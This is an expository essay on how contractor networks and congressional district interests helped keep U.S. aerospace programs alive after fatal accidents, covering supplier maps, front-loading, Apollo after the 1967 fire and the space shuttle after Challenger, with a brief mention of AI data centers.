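# How contractor networks and congressional districts protect programs after fatal accidents, and whether AI has such a network

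## How contracts and jobs turn into votes in Congress

The United States government buys its rockets, aircraft and weapons mostly from private companies, with money that Congress approves each year. The companies that win the largest contracts subcontract much of the work, often to firms in dozens of states. Members of Congress who vote on these programs are therefore often voting on jobs in their own states or districts. Political scientists call this distributive politics, and it is popularly known as pork barrel politics. *Greasing the Wheels* (Evans, 2004) defines distributive policy as policy that delivers separate benefits to particular states or districts while taxpayers everywhere share the cost.

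Such support matters most when a program is in trouble. Accidents killed crews in the Apollo, space shuttle and V-22 Osprey programs, and all three programs flew again. Contractors and the members of Congress who represented them may have helped, or there may be other explanations. Artificial intelligence now raises a similar question. Its developers are spending heavily on data centers, the buildings full of computers where they train and run their models. Whether a data center gives a member of Congress the same kind of stake as a rocket factory depends on how that stake arises.

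### How Congress pays for a program

The Constitution forbids the Treasury to spend money without an appropriation made by law. The House and Senate split spending decisions into two steps. An authorization is a law that sets up an agency or program and its rules. An appropriation provides the money, usually for one year. Saturno (2023) stresses in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, a Congressional Research Service guide, that an authorization alone provides no money. Congress can fund a program that has no current authorization, because the separation comes from the chambers' own rules.

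About a third of federal spending goes through 12 yearly appropriation acts, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process*. Congress funds weapons and spacecraft this way, so a program that takes fifteen years to build needs its money approved about fifteen times. Each time, opponents can try to cut it and supporters can lobby for it.

### From a contract to a member's office

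The prime contractor holds the main contract with the agency and is responsible for the whole product. Lockheed Martin is the prime contractor for the F-35, a fighter that the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps fly. A subcontractor, or supplier, does part of the work for the prime contractor or for another subcontractor. Much of the money goes to these suppliers. Lockheed Martin's *Where Does a Dollar Go?* (2026) reports that the company's aeronautics division had $30.3 billion in sales in 2025, of which 59 percent went to suppliers and raw materials and 25 percent to its own employees.

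One of those suppliers is Gamma, which has a little over 100 workers. It has sold to Lockheed Martin since 1990 and got its first F-35 order in 2004, two years before the aircraft first flew. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Lockheed Martin F-35 fighter jet bolsters North Texas economy*, Gamma invited business leaders and politicians to its premises and showed them the F-35 cockpit. The order pays local wages, which gives the owner a reason to care how the local representative votes and the representative a reason to listen to the owner.

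Program sponsors tell members about such firms, usually with a supplier map, which counts the companies and jobs a program pays for and the states and districts they are in. NASA's *2019 Deep Space Exploration Systems Supplier Locations* (2019) named five prime contractors and more than 3,800 suppliers, across all 50 states, for the rocket, capsule and ground equipment that became part of Artemis, the program to return astronauts to the Moon. *Artemis Suppliers* (2023), from Senator Cantwell's office, lists the Washington State suppliers by congressional district. It has 42 entries in eight of the state's ten districts. Three are for Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, and others are for a sign shop in Silverdale, a branch of an equipment-rental chain and an online metal shop. The list gives no dollar amounts, so readers cannot tell which firms depend on Artemis and which made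 only a small sale to it.

The suppliers then go to Washington. SpaceRef's *2023 SLS, Orion, EGS, and Gateway Suppliers Conference* (2023) invites two people from each company to spend three days at a Capitol Hill hotel, with a reception and meetings with members of Congress about their firm's part in the missions. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design reported that about 130 companies from 35 states took part in an earlier conference in the series, which was held online. One of them, the metals firm Constellium, met both of West Virginia's senators and two of its representatives.

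A supplier that doesn't visit Congress in person can send a form letter. Watch U.S. Fly's *Space Launch System (SLS) Letter of Support*, on a campaign website, inserts the company's name and city into a prewritten letter and uses its address to find the members of Congress who represent it. The letter first credits NASA's whole Moon-to-Mars effort with "supporting" about 96,400 jobs, then a few lines later presents about the same number as "direct" jobs created by Artemis alone.

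Governors also write to Congress. In April 2026, the Republican governor of Texas told four leading House members on defense that the F-35 supported 49,000 jobs in his state and asked them to fund 85 aircraft in the next fiscal year (Abbott, 2026). Three weeks later, Ohio's governor sent the Senate the same request in the same sentences, which suggests a common draft. The Democratic governors of Oregon and North Carolina also asked for at least 85 aircraft and cited their own job counts.

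The totals behind such letters depend on the counting method. Lockheed Martin's *Economic Impact* credits the F-35 with more than 290,000 American jobs and a yearly economic effect of $72 billion. The consultancy AeroDynamic Advisory calculated the dollar figure by adding $38 billion of indirect activity, derived from a multiplier, to $34 billion of direct activity. William Hartung, a frequent critic of the Pentagon, objected to an earlier Lockheed Martin count of 32,500 direct and 92,500 indirect jobs because he found the ratio of indirect to direct jobs far out of line with other studies. The company replied that it used methods accepted by industry and leading economists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lockheed exaggerates number of jobs on F-35 program, new report says* (2014).

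Some places also depend on a program more than others, which a large national total doesn't show. Axios' *Utah risks big losses if U.S. allies drop F-35 purchases* (2025) found that Utah has the second-most F-35 jobs per head of any state. A member of Congress whose constituents rely on a program that much has far more to fear from its cancellation than one whose district has a single small supplier and many other employers.

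### Shared cost, local gain

A company can win support from more representatives by using many small suppliers in many districts than by using a few large ones. Opalo's *Political Engineering and Defense Contracts in the United States* quotes a passage from *The Atlantic* in which James Fallows says that a $10 million parts contract builds one representative's support, two $5 million contracts are twice as good, and three $3 million contracts are better still.

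The theory behind this goes back to *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs* (Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen, 1981). As Evans explains the paper's argument, a member of Congress can count the part of a project's spending that goes to their home district or state as a benefit, although an economist would count it as a cost. Taxpayers across the country cover the bill, so the member has little reason to ask whether the project is worth its price.

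Suppose a program costs $1 billion and the 435 House districts split the cost equally, each paying about $2.3 million in taxes. A district that receives a $3 million contract comes out about $0.7 million ahead. The $1 billion is enough for 333 such contracts, more than the 218 districts needed for a House majority.

| Size of each contract | Districts ahead | Net gain for each | Districts behind |
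|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100 | $7.7 million | 335 |
| $4.5 million | 222 | $2.2 million | 213 |
| $3 million | 333 | $0.7 million | 102 |

The gains and losses in each row cancel out, apart from rounding. Nothing in the table depends on whether the program works.

The example makes strong assumptions. Richer districts in fact pay more tax than poorer ones. The Senate votes too, and there each state has two votes whatever its size. Members also follow party, conviction and donors. The example further treats a cut as money returned to taxpayers, when Congress might spend it on something else. The boldest assumption is that every contract dollar counts as local gain. Let C be the program's cost, B its value to the whole country, s the contract money that reaches a district, and w the fraction of that money which people there feel as a gain. Counting only these interests, a member should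 vote yes when

w × s + B/435 > C/435.

The table sets w at 1 and B at 0. If only a quarter of each contract dollar ends up as local pay, roughly the share that Lockheed Martin's aeronautics division spends on its own employees, a district needs a $9.2 million contract to break even, and $1 billion covers only 108 such contracts. But if B is larger than C, every district gains even without a contract, so a wide majority for a program doesn't prove that contracts produced it.

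The argument holds despite the low value of w because people notice the spending much more than the taxes that fund it. A House district has about 760,000 residents, so its $2.3 million share of the taxes is about $3 per person, and hardly anyone will write to a representative about $3. The $3 million goes to one firm, whose owner and workers know exactly where it comes from. Evans adds that when a benefit goes to an organized interest, such as a business, that interest may reward the member more with campaign contributions than with votes.

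Congressional leaders can target favors at individual members more precisely than contractors can target contracts. When Representative Dan Rostenkowski steered the tax reform of 1985 and 1986 through his committee, he gave special tax breaks to colleagues and left out those who planned to vote against the bill. A prime contractor can seldom punish one member that way. A supplier keeps its order as long as the program survives, however its representative voted, so the representative's stake is in the survival of the program as a whole.

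### Front-loading and political engineering

The arithmetic so far leaves out timing, which matters a great deal. *Defense Power Games* (Spinney, 1990), an essay by an analyst in the office of the Secretary of Defense, describes two tactics that Pentagon staff used one after the other. Front-loading means winning approval for a program by understating its future cost. Political engineering means spreading the program's dollars and jobs over as many important congressional districts as possible, so that Congress finds it hard to stop the program once the true cost comes out.

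Each tactic makes up for the other's weakness. At the start, no jobs depend on the program, so an honest price might prevent its approval, while a low one gets it through. Costs inevitably rise, but by then suppliers have hired people. In Spinney's view, complicated machines suit both tactics because their cost is harder to predict and they have more parts to subcontract. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991), a book about civilian technology projects, describes similar timing. According to The American Prospect's summary, it argues that costs and benefits carry most weight before a program begins, and that pressure to protect jobs peaks once the work is under way.

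Spinney's best evidence that initial price estimates are too low is in *Statement* (2002), his testimony to a House subcommittee, which compared successive five-year plans for the Navy's F-18 fighter with what happened. The Navy planned to buy 150 to 200 aircraft a year but never bought more than 84. Budget cuts cannot explain the shortfall, because the Navy spent more on the aircraft than planned in the first six years of production; each one cost more than the planners had assumed. He argued that honest mistakes would be sometimes too high and sometimes too low, whereas these erred in the same direction year after year. This pattern establishes a bias but not a plot, because engineers and officers who believe in a program can sincerely be too hopeful about it.

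Spinney's budget figures suggest that programs already under way are hard to cancel. Between 1983 and 1987 Congress gave the Pentagon $305 billion less than it had planned for, but only one major investment program was canceled, the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, and that was for poor performance. In 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney reviewed six aircraft programs and trimmed them rather than canceling any. He cut the number of C-17 transports by 43 percent, which lowered the program's total cost by 28 percent and raised the price of each aircraft by 25 percent. In the same period, the maker of the B-2 bomber published its list of districts to fend off cancellation, which is the best-known use of a supplier map.

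But Spinney also describes a case where the method failed. In December 1982 Navy Secretary John Lehman said it was too late for anyone to stop his plan for 600 ships, because "we front-loaded the budget". Congress still stopped short of 600 because other constituencies wanted the money. The Clinch River breeder reactor, a civilian project in Tennessee, had subcontractors all over the country. In her interview with Michaud, *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, Cohen said that the reasons for building it had collapsed by 1975 and that the government kept trying for another eight years. On that evidence, a contractor network can delay the end of a program without preventing it.

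### What a fatal accident tests

A fatal accident changes the case for a program but leaves its contracts in the same districts. The agency stops flights or deliveries, and investigators examine the design, the management and the contractor's conduct, often in public. Members who lost earlier votes on the program have a new chance to reopen them, and they can cite a higher cost if repairs are expensive. National attention should also weaken the influence of local interests. The American Prospect concludes from Cohen and Noll's work that party and ideology matter more as an issue becomes more visible. But suppliers whose orders are at risk also have more reason to call their representatives.

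Deaths do not always turn Congress against spending, because members can read a failure as proof that a program needs more money as well as proof that it is bad. According to Spinney, the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in April 1980, which ended in burning aircraft, helped build support for a larger defense budget.

Several things can happen afterwards:

- Cancellation. Congress or the president ends the program and the suppliers lose their orders.
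- Suspension. Flights or deliveries stop for months or years. Payments to contractors may go on in the meantime.
- Redesign. The program resumes with changed hardware, often as extra paid work for the firms that built the original.
- Continuation. Work resumes much as before.
- Replacement. The program ends, and the same firms build its successor.

A program can be suspended, redesigned and continued, then replaced decades later. Replacement ends the program but leaves its contractor network in place, so whether a program survived is a separate question from whether its contractors kept their work.

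A program may survive for reasons other than its contractor network, and each case needs checking against them. A president may want the program, and members of his party may follow him. The armed forces may need it, allies may have been promised a part in it, or, in spaceflight, national prestige may depend on it. Members of Congress may be unwilling to write off billions already spent. Or there may be no substitute, so cancellation would leave the country unable to do something it considers essential. These reasons often coincide with a large contractor network, since big, old, important programs tend to have both.

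Disagreements between Congress and the executive are the best cases for separating the influence of local jobs from that of presidential backing and military need. If Congress funds more than the president and the military asked for, presidential backing cannot be the reason, and military need becomes a weaker one. Davis (2014), in *Politics and Procurement*, a Marine officer's thesis, examines how Congress made the Army buy Abrams tanks it had not requested. Davis concludes that the reasons members give, among them national security and the survival of specialized factories, hide their aim of bringing work to their districts. He may dismiss those reasons too quickly, because a closed tank factory can be slow to reopen, and a member with no tank workers in their district could worry about that too.

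Voting patterns are a second kind of evidence, and statistical studies have tested them. If contracts matter, members with more contract work in their states or districts should support a program more than colleagues of the same party and outlook who have less. Even if they do, their support may have come first, because a prime contractor may place work with members who already favor the program, and those members may seek seats on the committees that oversee it. A member who changes sides after a contract arrives or leaves is stronger evidence. Supplier maps, visits and form letters prove only that companies tried to win votes. The contractor explanation would be weaker if Congress killed a program with suppliers in most states, or if members with no contracts to lose supported a program as much as those with contracts.

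## Apollo after the 1967 fire

Apollo was the NASA program that put astronauts on the Moon. President Kennedy proposed it in May 1961, six weeks after a Soviet cosmonaut became the first person in space, and set the end of the decade as the deadline. By 1965 the program had the widest civilian contractor network of its time. In January 1967 a fire killed three Apollo astronauts, three days after the White House sent Congress NASA's budget request for the next year.

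### How Webb built the network

James Webb, who ran NASA from 1961 to 1968, had been President Truman's budget director and doubted that the enthusiasm of 1961 would last. According to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, a NASA history republished online, he tried to tie the president and Congress to a long-term commitment, without much success. He did better at using Apollo's funds to win NASA influential supporters. He also inflated the initial cost estimates so that the agency could still reach the Moon if Congress gave it less than it asked for, which was the opposite of the front-loading that Spinney described in weapons programs.

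NASA's annual budget rose from $500 million in 1960 to $5.2 billion in 1965, and 80 to 90 percent of it went to outside contracts. Over the same period, the number of contractor employees on NASA work rose from 36,500 to 376,700, while NASA's own staff grew from 10,000 to about 36,000. *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, a NASA history republished by Apollo Explorer, puts the peak at 390,000 people in industry, 33,000 at NASA and 10,000 in universities. The familiar figure of 400,000 is therefore about right for the mid-1960s, and roughly nine in ten worked for contractors. That figure covers all of NASA's projects, although crewed spaceflight employed about two thirds of the scientists and engineers.

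The new government sites were mostly in the South. NASA opened the Manned Spacecraft Center near Houston and a rocket test site in Mississippi, and greatly enlarged its launch center in Florida. Many of the main contracts went to companies elsewhere. Boeing built the first stage of the Saturn V, the Moon rocket, in Louisiana. North American Aviation, a California company, built the second stage, the main engines and the command module, the capsule in which the crew traveled. Douglas, also in California, built the third stage, IBM supplied the rocket's instruments, and Grumman built the lunar lander on Long Island, New York. American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* records that the Saturn V's prime contractors had more than 250 subcontractors.

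Political influence is clearest in the choice of Houston. When NASA picked the site in 1961, the vice president, the Speaker of the House and Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee that wrote NASA's appropriation, were all Texans. Houston's mayor later credited Thomas, the construction executive George Brown and Rice University, according to a local history published by NASA. But the city also had a good port and was well placed relative to NASA's rocket center in Alabama and the launch site in Florida. Another suitable city might have won if the Texas delegation had been less powerful, but it is harder to argue that NASA accepted a bad site.

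NASA placed most of its prime contracts where industry already had the capacity to do the work. Southern California, New York and the Boston area had aircraft and electronics firms before NASA existed, and the agency needed contractors with the expertise to build spacecraft. Congress repeatedly urged NASA to spread its research money over more regions. NASA pointed to its subcontracts in reply, but there is little sign that it chose firms in order to distribute the work more evenly.

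Once a site was in place, contractors moved to it. Representative Olin Teague of Texas, who chaired the House subcommittee on crewed spaceflight, recorded about $865 million in NASA awards to businesses and nonprofit institutions in 11 Texas cities up to 1968. Houston received $644 million of that, and three quarters of Houston's share went to five national companies: General Electric, Philco-Ford, IBM, TRW and Lockheed. By 1963, 103 space companies had opened offices near the city. Political influence had helped place one government center in Texas, and that center then led national firms to employ people in the state.

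### The fire and North American Aviation

On 27 January 1967, a fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee while they were rehearsing a launch in a command module on the pad in Florida. The cabin held pure oxygen above sea-level pressure and a lot of flammable material, and no one could open the hatch in time.

North American was an obvious target because its performance had worried NASA for years. In late 1965 General Samuel Phillips, the Apollo program director, had led a highly critical review of why the company's spacecraft and rocket stage were late and over budget. NASA's *Phillips Report* says Webb was apparently unaware of the resulting document when it came to light after the fire. *Time* reported that the company had once run $250 million over budget in a single year, until NASA made it cut 3,000 employees the agency considered unnecessary.

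Congress was angry with NASA as well as with the company, because the agency had not told it about these problems. Webb refused to hand over key documents and argued that publishing them would damage NASA's relations with its contractor. Representative John Wydler of New York accused him of "an obsession with secrecy", and Ken Hechler of West Virginia promised to be more skeptical of NASA in future, as Time's *Space* reported. Grumman was a large employer in Wydler's state, but he had reason to complain regardless, because he sat on an oversight committee and had found out that NASA was withholding information from it. Webb, whose agency was North American's customer, defended the company in that exchange, saying that the faults in workmanship and management had since been fixed. The House space committee's chairman, George Miller, was a Californian and may have helped North American, but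 NASA had its own reasons to keep the company.

NASA had an unusually good chance to drop North American, the company that built the capsule. Its contract had expired on 3 December 1966, and the legal position was unclear when the fire broke out. In April 1967, the official in charge of Apollo's program control nevertheless recommended a follow-on contract with the company, with bonuses tied more to quality and flight performance and less to speed. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* explains why recovery seemed possible. The burned capsule was an early version meant only for Earth orbit, and North American was already well advanced on an improved version for the Moon. A new company would have had to start again with less than three years left before the deadline.

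The company gave up any bonus on the burned spacecraft and agreed not to charge for changes that resulted from the accident, such as a hatch that opened outward in five seconds. Time's *Corporations* reported that it also replaced Harrison Storms, the head of its space division, with William Bergen, who had recently come from a rival aerospace firm. NASA told Congress in 1969 that the fire had still added about $410 million to Apollo's direct costs, mainly for modifying spacecraft, and had delayed the first crewed flight by about 18 months.

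Webb told Congress that he was reducing North American's share of Apollo. Boeing received a contract to check that the parts built by different companies would work together. The contract cost $73 million in one year. According to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, many of the launch center's staff regarded it as a public relations exercise to convince Congress that NASA took safety seriously. General Electric took on more systems analysis and ground support, and Webb also wanted a third firm to adapt 16 of North American's capsules for later missions. Boeing and General Electric were already Apollo contractors, so penalizing North American brought extra income to two other members of the network.

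### The budget for fiscal 1968

NASA asked for $5.1 billion for fiscal 1968, the year that began in July 1967. Congress cut the request by $517 million, about 10 percent, and divided the reduction very unevenly. Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before* gives the results Webb reported to the Senate in November.

| Program | Requested ($ million) | Appropriated ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
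| Apollo | 2,546.5 | 2,496.0 | −2% |
| Apollo Applications | 454.7 | 315.5 | −31% |
| Lunar and planetary probes | 142.0 | 125.0 | −12% |
| Voyager | 71.5 | 0 | −100% |
| Advanced mission studies | 8.0 | 0 | −100% |

Apollo Applications was NASA's plan to keep using Apollo's rockets and capsules after the first landing, mainly for a workshop in Earth orbit. Webb later moved some of the program's remaining money to tracking stations, leaving it with $253 million, little more than half the request. Voyager was a planned robotic mission to Mars, unrelated to the later probes of that name. In August, when Voyager was already in trouble, the Houston center asked companies for proposals to study crewed missions to Mars. That looked like the start of another Apollo, and Congress ended all work on Voyager.

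The fire can't explain why Congress spared Apollo and cut its successors, because the same pattern appeared in NASA's budget before the fire. *Budgetary restraints* (Physics Today, February 1966) reported that the cost of the Vietnam War had forced NASA to cancel a solar observatory and postpone Voyager, while Apollo stayed on schedule. For fiscal 1967, the president reduced NASA's request from $5.58 billion to $5.012 billion, and Congress cut it to $4.968 billion. Apollo was barely cut, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, but the White House budget office cut Apollo Applications.

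Congress cut $517 million from NASA's budget in 1967. In August 1966 the Senate had rejected two cuts proposed by Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin, the first of half a billion dollars and the second of about $150 million. Don Fuqua, a Florida Democrat who later chaired the House space subcommittee, thought the fire had the most effect on members who had been neither firm supporters nor firm critics of NASA. This is plausible, since they had the least reason to forgive the agency. But the forecast of the federal deficit had also risen during 1967, from $8.1 billion to as much as $29 billion, and President Johnson said he would not oppose the reduction. American Spacecraft's *Years of Uncertainty, 1967-1969* suggests that NASA might have come through the accident without serious consequences in more prosperous times. Because the fire and the larger deficit came in the same budget year,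 nobody can say how much of the cut each accounts for.

### What the network could not protect

By the time of the fire, the network had been shrinking for more than a year. NASA's appropriations peaked at $5.25 billion in fiscal 1965 and then fell twice. NASA's staffing figures imply that contractors had about 376,000 people on its work in June 1965, 360,000 a year later, 273,000 in June 1967 and 211,000 in June 1968. NASA's *After Apollo, What Next?* records that in January 1967 Teague, the chairman of the crewed spaceflight subcommittee, told a friend in Texas to expect space employment to drop from 400,000 to 200,000 and said that Grumman's workforce was already falling fast. He blamed the lack of a follow-on program, "all because of money", but could not prevent the job losses.

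Some of that decline was inevitable, because designing and testing a rocket takes far more people than building more copies. Webb had expected money and manpower to peak in 1965 or 1966. Whether the network could obtain new work to replace the old is a fairer test of the contractor explanation. Apollo Applications, which would have employed several of the same firms, lost almost a third of its requested funding. In 1968 NASA stopped production of the Saturn V at the fifteenth rocket. By 1970 it had closed its electronics research center in Massachusetts and put its Mississippi test site, built for Apollo, on standby.

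The contractor explanation can plausibly account for what happened to Apollo Applications. The program was still mostly plans in 1967, so few workers would lose their jobs if it shrank, and Cohen and Noll found that pressure to protect jobs peaks once work is under way. On that view, Congress protected existing jobs rather than future ones. The Saturn V is harder to explain, because it had the factories, trained workers and suppliers in many states that are supposed to protect a program, and they did not save it.

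Individual members of Congress fit the theory only loosely. All four committees that dealt with NASA's budget had chairmen from states or regions with large NASA contracts, which surely helped in the good years. But Senator Margaret Chase Smith steadily supported NASA although it did very little business in her state of Maine. Senator Stuart Symington came from Missouri, where McDonnell had built the Mercury and Gemini spacecraft, yet in 1966 he was ready to vote for Proxmire's smaller cut. Webb recalled warning Symington that he would treat the vote as a personal vote of confidence. On another occasion, NASA defeated a cut of nearly $1 billion by telling the chairmen of other appropriations subcommittees that their own areas might be next. That appeal relied on the chairmen's interest in their own authority, so it would have worked even on a chairman whose state or district had no space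 contracts.

The lunar deadline explains the pattern of cuts better. Kennedy had publicly promised a landing by the end of the 1960s, and after his assassination Webb sometimes presented Apollo as a tribute to him. According to The Space Review, Johnson's budget director, Charles Schultze, twice argued against keeping the deadline. In early 1966 he recommended delaying the landing until the 1970s, and Johnson refused. In 1967 he suggested that NASA would probably miss the date and that "it would be better to abandon this goal now". Apollo kept nearly all its money that year. Johnson was willing to give up NASA's later plans, but not the landing, to save his social programs and pay for the war.

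If the deadline protected Apollo, that protection should have ended once NASA met it, and broadly it did. Astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, NASA later canceled the last three planned landings, and the final crew returned in December 1972. The agency's budget fell for nine years in a row from fiscal 1967.

Competition with the Soviet Union was the reason for the deadline, so the two explanations overlap. Apart from the deadline, though, competition explains less of what Congress did in 1967. The landing was the only contest with a definite endpoint, but the Soviet Union was also sending probes to other planets. A Congress determined to compete in every area would have had as good a reason to keep Voyager as to keep Apollo.

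The network may still have had a small effect. Without it, Proxmire might have won in 1966, and Congress might have cut more than 2 percent from Apollo after the fire. The landing goal and the large payroll were both reasons to finish Apollo, so the fiscal 1968 vote doesn't show which mattered more. They favored different choices about what NASA should build next, and the decision went against protecting the payroll. North American fared better than most of its Apollo workers, since it built the space shuttle's orbiters after a merger and a change of name.

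## The space shuttle after Challenger

President Nixon approved the space shuttle at the start of an election year, which led to North American's contract to build the orbiter. The shuttle, which first flew in 1981, had a winged orbiter for crew and cargo, a disposable fuel tank and two reusable solid-fuel boosters. On 28 January 1986, hot gas leaked through a joint in one of Challenger's boosters. The vehicle broke up less than two minutes after launch, killing all seven people aboard. By then the shuttle had contractors across the country, and the United States had no other way to send people into space.

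### Nixon's decision and California's jobs

NASA had hoped to follow the Moon landings with an expedition to Mars. According to Logsdon's *Lessons from the Past* (2014), Nixon rejected that plan and told NASA's administrator in January 1970 that the public wanted cuts in space spending. In October George Low, a senior NASA official, argued more successfully that a shuttle would let the country keep flying astronauts without committing to a large new goal. A year later, the chairman of a panel of presidential science advisers reported that most members didn't think the program would be viable without the kind of long-term commitment that had sustained Apollo.

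Nixon announced his approval of the space shuttle on 5 January 1972. His budget director, George Shultz, had urged him to accept the plan, according to the National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision*. The Space Review, reviewing Logsdon's book on Nixon and space, gives three motives for the decision: to keep Americans flying in space, to have a vehicle the military might use, and to employ aerospace workers in California, which Nixon considered a key state in the 1972 election. NASA had promised much cheaper launches, but Logsdon found that the economic case played no part in the final decision.

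Employment on NASA programs fell by more than 300,000 between 1965 and 1971, according to *Future of the U.S. Space Industrial Base*, a review from the early 1990s. In September 1971 North American Rockwell, as the company was then called, published its own study of what the shuttle would do for Southern California's economy.

A House majority requires votes from many districts, but a president seeking a second term gains more from jobs in one large state he might lose, and California already had much of the industry. Nixon's support for space jobs had limits, since in 1971 he was also looking for ways to cancel the last two Apollo missions. His support for the shuttle and his wish to cancel those missions are both consistent with wanting to keep astronauts flying at low cost, and the California jobs probably made the shuttle more attractive to him.

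### The network in 1986

Rockwell subcontracted large parts of the orbiter. According to American Spacecraft's *Economic Impacts of Space Shuttle*, Grumman, which had built the lunar lander, made the wing, Fairchild-Republic the tail, General Dynamics the middle of the fuselage and McDonnell Douglas the maneuvering system. Rockwell's own division in Tulsa made the cargo doors.

The hearings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission, 1986) include a national map of the NASA centers and contractors that supported the program. Besides Rockwell, the largest contractors were Martin Marietta, which built the fuel tanks; Lockheed, which refurbished the orbiters between flights; and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters. The Los Angeles Times article *Space Industry Goes Into 'State of Shock'* reported that more than two thirds of the country's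 space industry was on the West Coast.

NASA's contracts as a whole reached every state between 1979 and 1988, but NASA's *Finances and Procurement* reports that the agency's top fifty contractors received between 82 and 86 percent of the money. In 2011, NASA expected to buy goods and services in 396 of the 435 House districts, according to Overby's *Congressional Support Impacts How NASA Spends* (2011), though many of those purchases could have been small.

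### How a study counted 209,000 jobs

In *Impact of the Space Program on the U.S. Economy*, Bezdek and Wendling argued that NASA's spending helped far more places than its list of contracts suggested. They estimated that $8.6 billion of procurement in fiscal 1987 generated $17.8 billion in sales and 209,000 private-sector jobs. The estimate covers all NASA procurement, not only the shuttle's, and excludes NASA's own employees. The NASA Alumni League helped pay for the research.

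They used an input-output model, which follows purchases from one industry to the next. A contractor buys steel, the steel mill buys electricity, the power company buys turbines, and the turbine factory buys more steel. Let d be NASA's direct purchases from each industry, and let A be a table of what each industry buys from the others for every dollar of its own output. Total sales, x, are then

x = d + Ad + A²d + … = (I − A)⁻¹d,

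where I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. In an economy with only one industry, firms that spent 52 cents of each dollar on supplies would turn $1 of orders into about $2.10 of sales. That is the study's multiplier of 2.1.

The model then converts sales into jobs, using the labor each industry needs per dollar of output. Direct jobs come from NASA's own purchases, and indirect jobs come from any later round of buying. The results include more secretaries than electrical engineers and more bookkeepers than aeronautical engineers.

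In 1987, California, Texas, Florida, Maryland and Alabama received 70 percent of the contract money, but indirect jobs were spread more evenly. The same consulting firm, Management Information Services, repeated the analysis for NASA's proposed 1990 budget in *The Private Sector Economic and Employment Benefits to the Nation* (1989). It estimated 237,000 jobs, a little over half of them in those five states.

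| State | Estimated jobs, fiscal 1990 | Share of total | Total sales per dollar of direct sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 70,332 | 29.7% | $1.80 |
| Texas | 19,528 | 8.3% | $1.80 |
| Florida | 14,756 | 6.2% | $1.10 |
| Alabama | 8,582 | 3.6% | $1.40 |
| Ohio | 8,545 | 3.6% | $3.80 |
| Michigan | 4,582 | 1.9% | $14.00 |
| Indiana | 3,253 | 1.4% | $12.00 |

Michigan's ratio is high mainly because the state received so little directly. The figures imply direct sales of about $37 million there, compared with about $1.2 billion in Florida. Utah, where Thiokol made the boosters, had 5,895 of the jobs, more than Michigan, although Michigan had about five times as many people.

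Indirect jobs also bring a program less political support than direct ones. Bezdek and Wendling observed that many of these workers did not know they had a stake in the space program. A steelworker whose mill supplies a turbine factory has no reason to call a representative about the shuttle. The total is a reasonable estimate of how much work NASA's orders involved, but a poor one of how many people would defend them.

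It also doesn't measure how many jobs the country would have lost without NASA. Congress could have spent the money on something else or left it with taxpayers, and that would have supported jobs too. The sales total also counts the same steel more than once, first when the mill sells it and again in the price of the turbine.

In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) instead studied how manufacturing actually grew in places that received space-race contracts. Companies with NASA contracts often increased employment and investment by 35 to 50 percent, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, but other industries in the same county gained little. Kantor and Whalley estimated a multiplier of about 0.3, or 30 cents of extra local output per federal dollar. Their figure covers an earlier period and measures output rather than total sales, so it can't simply replace 2.1.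 The results suggest that the firms holding the contracts received most of the benefit.

### A new orbiter

The accident left NASA with three orbiters. Within a day, a Wall Street analyst told the Los Angeles Times that the agency would need a fourth and perhaps a fifth to keep to its schedule. Rockwell and its subcontractors had a head start on a replacement because they had already built a spare fuselage, wings and tail under a half-billion-dollar program.

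President Reagan announced in August 1986 that NASA would build a replacement for Challenger. Rockwell assembled the new orbiter, Endeavour, at Palmdale, California, and it first flew in 1992. Congress provided most of the money almost at once, which gave later opponents fewer chances to stop the orbiter in the yearly budget. For fiscal 1987, NASA requested $3.34 billion for the account that covered the shuttle and most of its tracking network, and Congress appropriated $5.72 billion. The extra $2.37 billion is only a rough guide to the orbiter's price, since the account also funded other things. The next year's appropriation fell to $3.91 billion.

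The lack of any other American crewed vehicle explains this decision at least as well as the contractors' interest in it does. NASA had stopped making the Saturn V, and its last Apollo capsule had flown in 1975. Canceling the shuttle would have ended American human spaceflight for years. The military was also planning to launch an observation satellite that only the shuttle could carry.

Unmanned rockets could also launch most satellites. According to a NASA history, the shuttle launched 29 satellites between November 1982 and January 1986, and unmanned rockets launched another 29. After the accident, Reagan took most commercial satellites off the shuttle but kept it for astronauts. Contractor influence does not easily explain this decision, because fewer flights meant fewer orders for tanks and boosters. The decision makes sense if the government kept the shuttle chiefly for work that nothing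 else could do.

The country had no substitute for the shuttle in 1986 because Nixon had given up Apollo's rocket and made crewed flight depend on the shuttle between 1970 and 1972. If California's jobs helped persuade him, they may have done more to protect the program in 1986 than any lobbying after the accident.

### Morton Thiokol keeps the boosters

Thiokol was in a much weaker position than Rockwell, because a joint in its boosters had caused the accident. The joint's rubber O-ring seals had stiffened in the cold. The night before the launch, the company's engineers had warned against it, but its executives and NASA managers overruled them. Morton Thiokol had its headquarters in Chicago and built the boosters at Brigham City, Utah, although Axios' *How the Challenger tragedy became a decision-making parable* (2026) describes it as based in Ogden, a larger city to the south.

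Thiokol's monopoly on the shuttle's booster motors was in question before the accident. NASA had chosen the company in 1973 and considered a second supplier as early as 1974. In January 1986, after repeated delays, NASA announced that it would seek one, according to *NASA's Procurement of Solid Rocket Booster Motors* (1986), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Possible bidders complained that the rules would discourage competition. Thiokol was meanwhile negotiating an order for 120 more boosters, enough for 60 flights. NASA suspended its plans for a second supplier after the accident.

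The Los Angeles Times' *Morton Thiokol Faces Stiff Competition* reported that the company's rivals Hercules, Aerojet, United Technologies and Atlantic Research were lobbying for NASA to pay the $100 million to $200 million cost of qualifying a second supplier. The shuttle brought in about a fifth of Morton Thiokol's profits, and NASA was paying the company for tests connected with the accident investigation.

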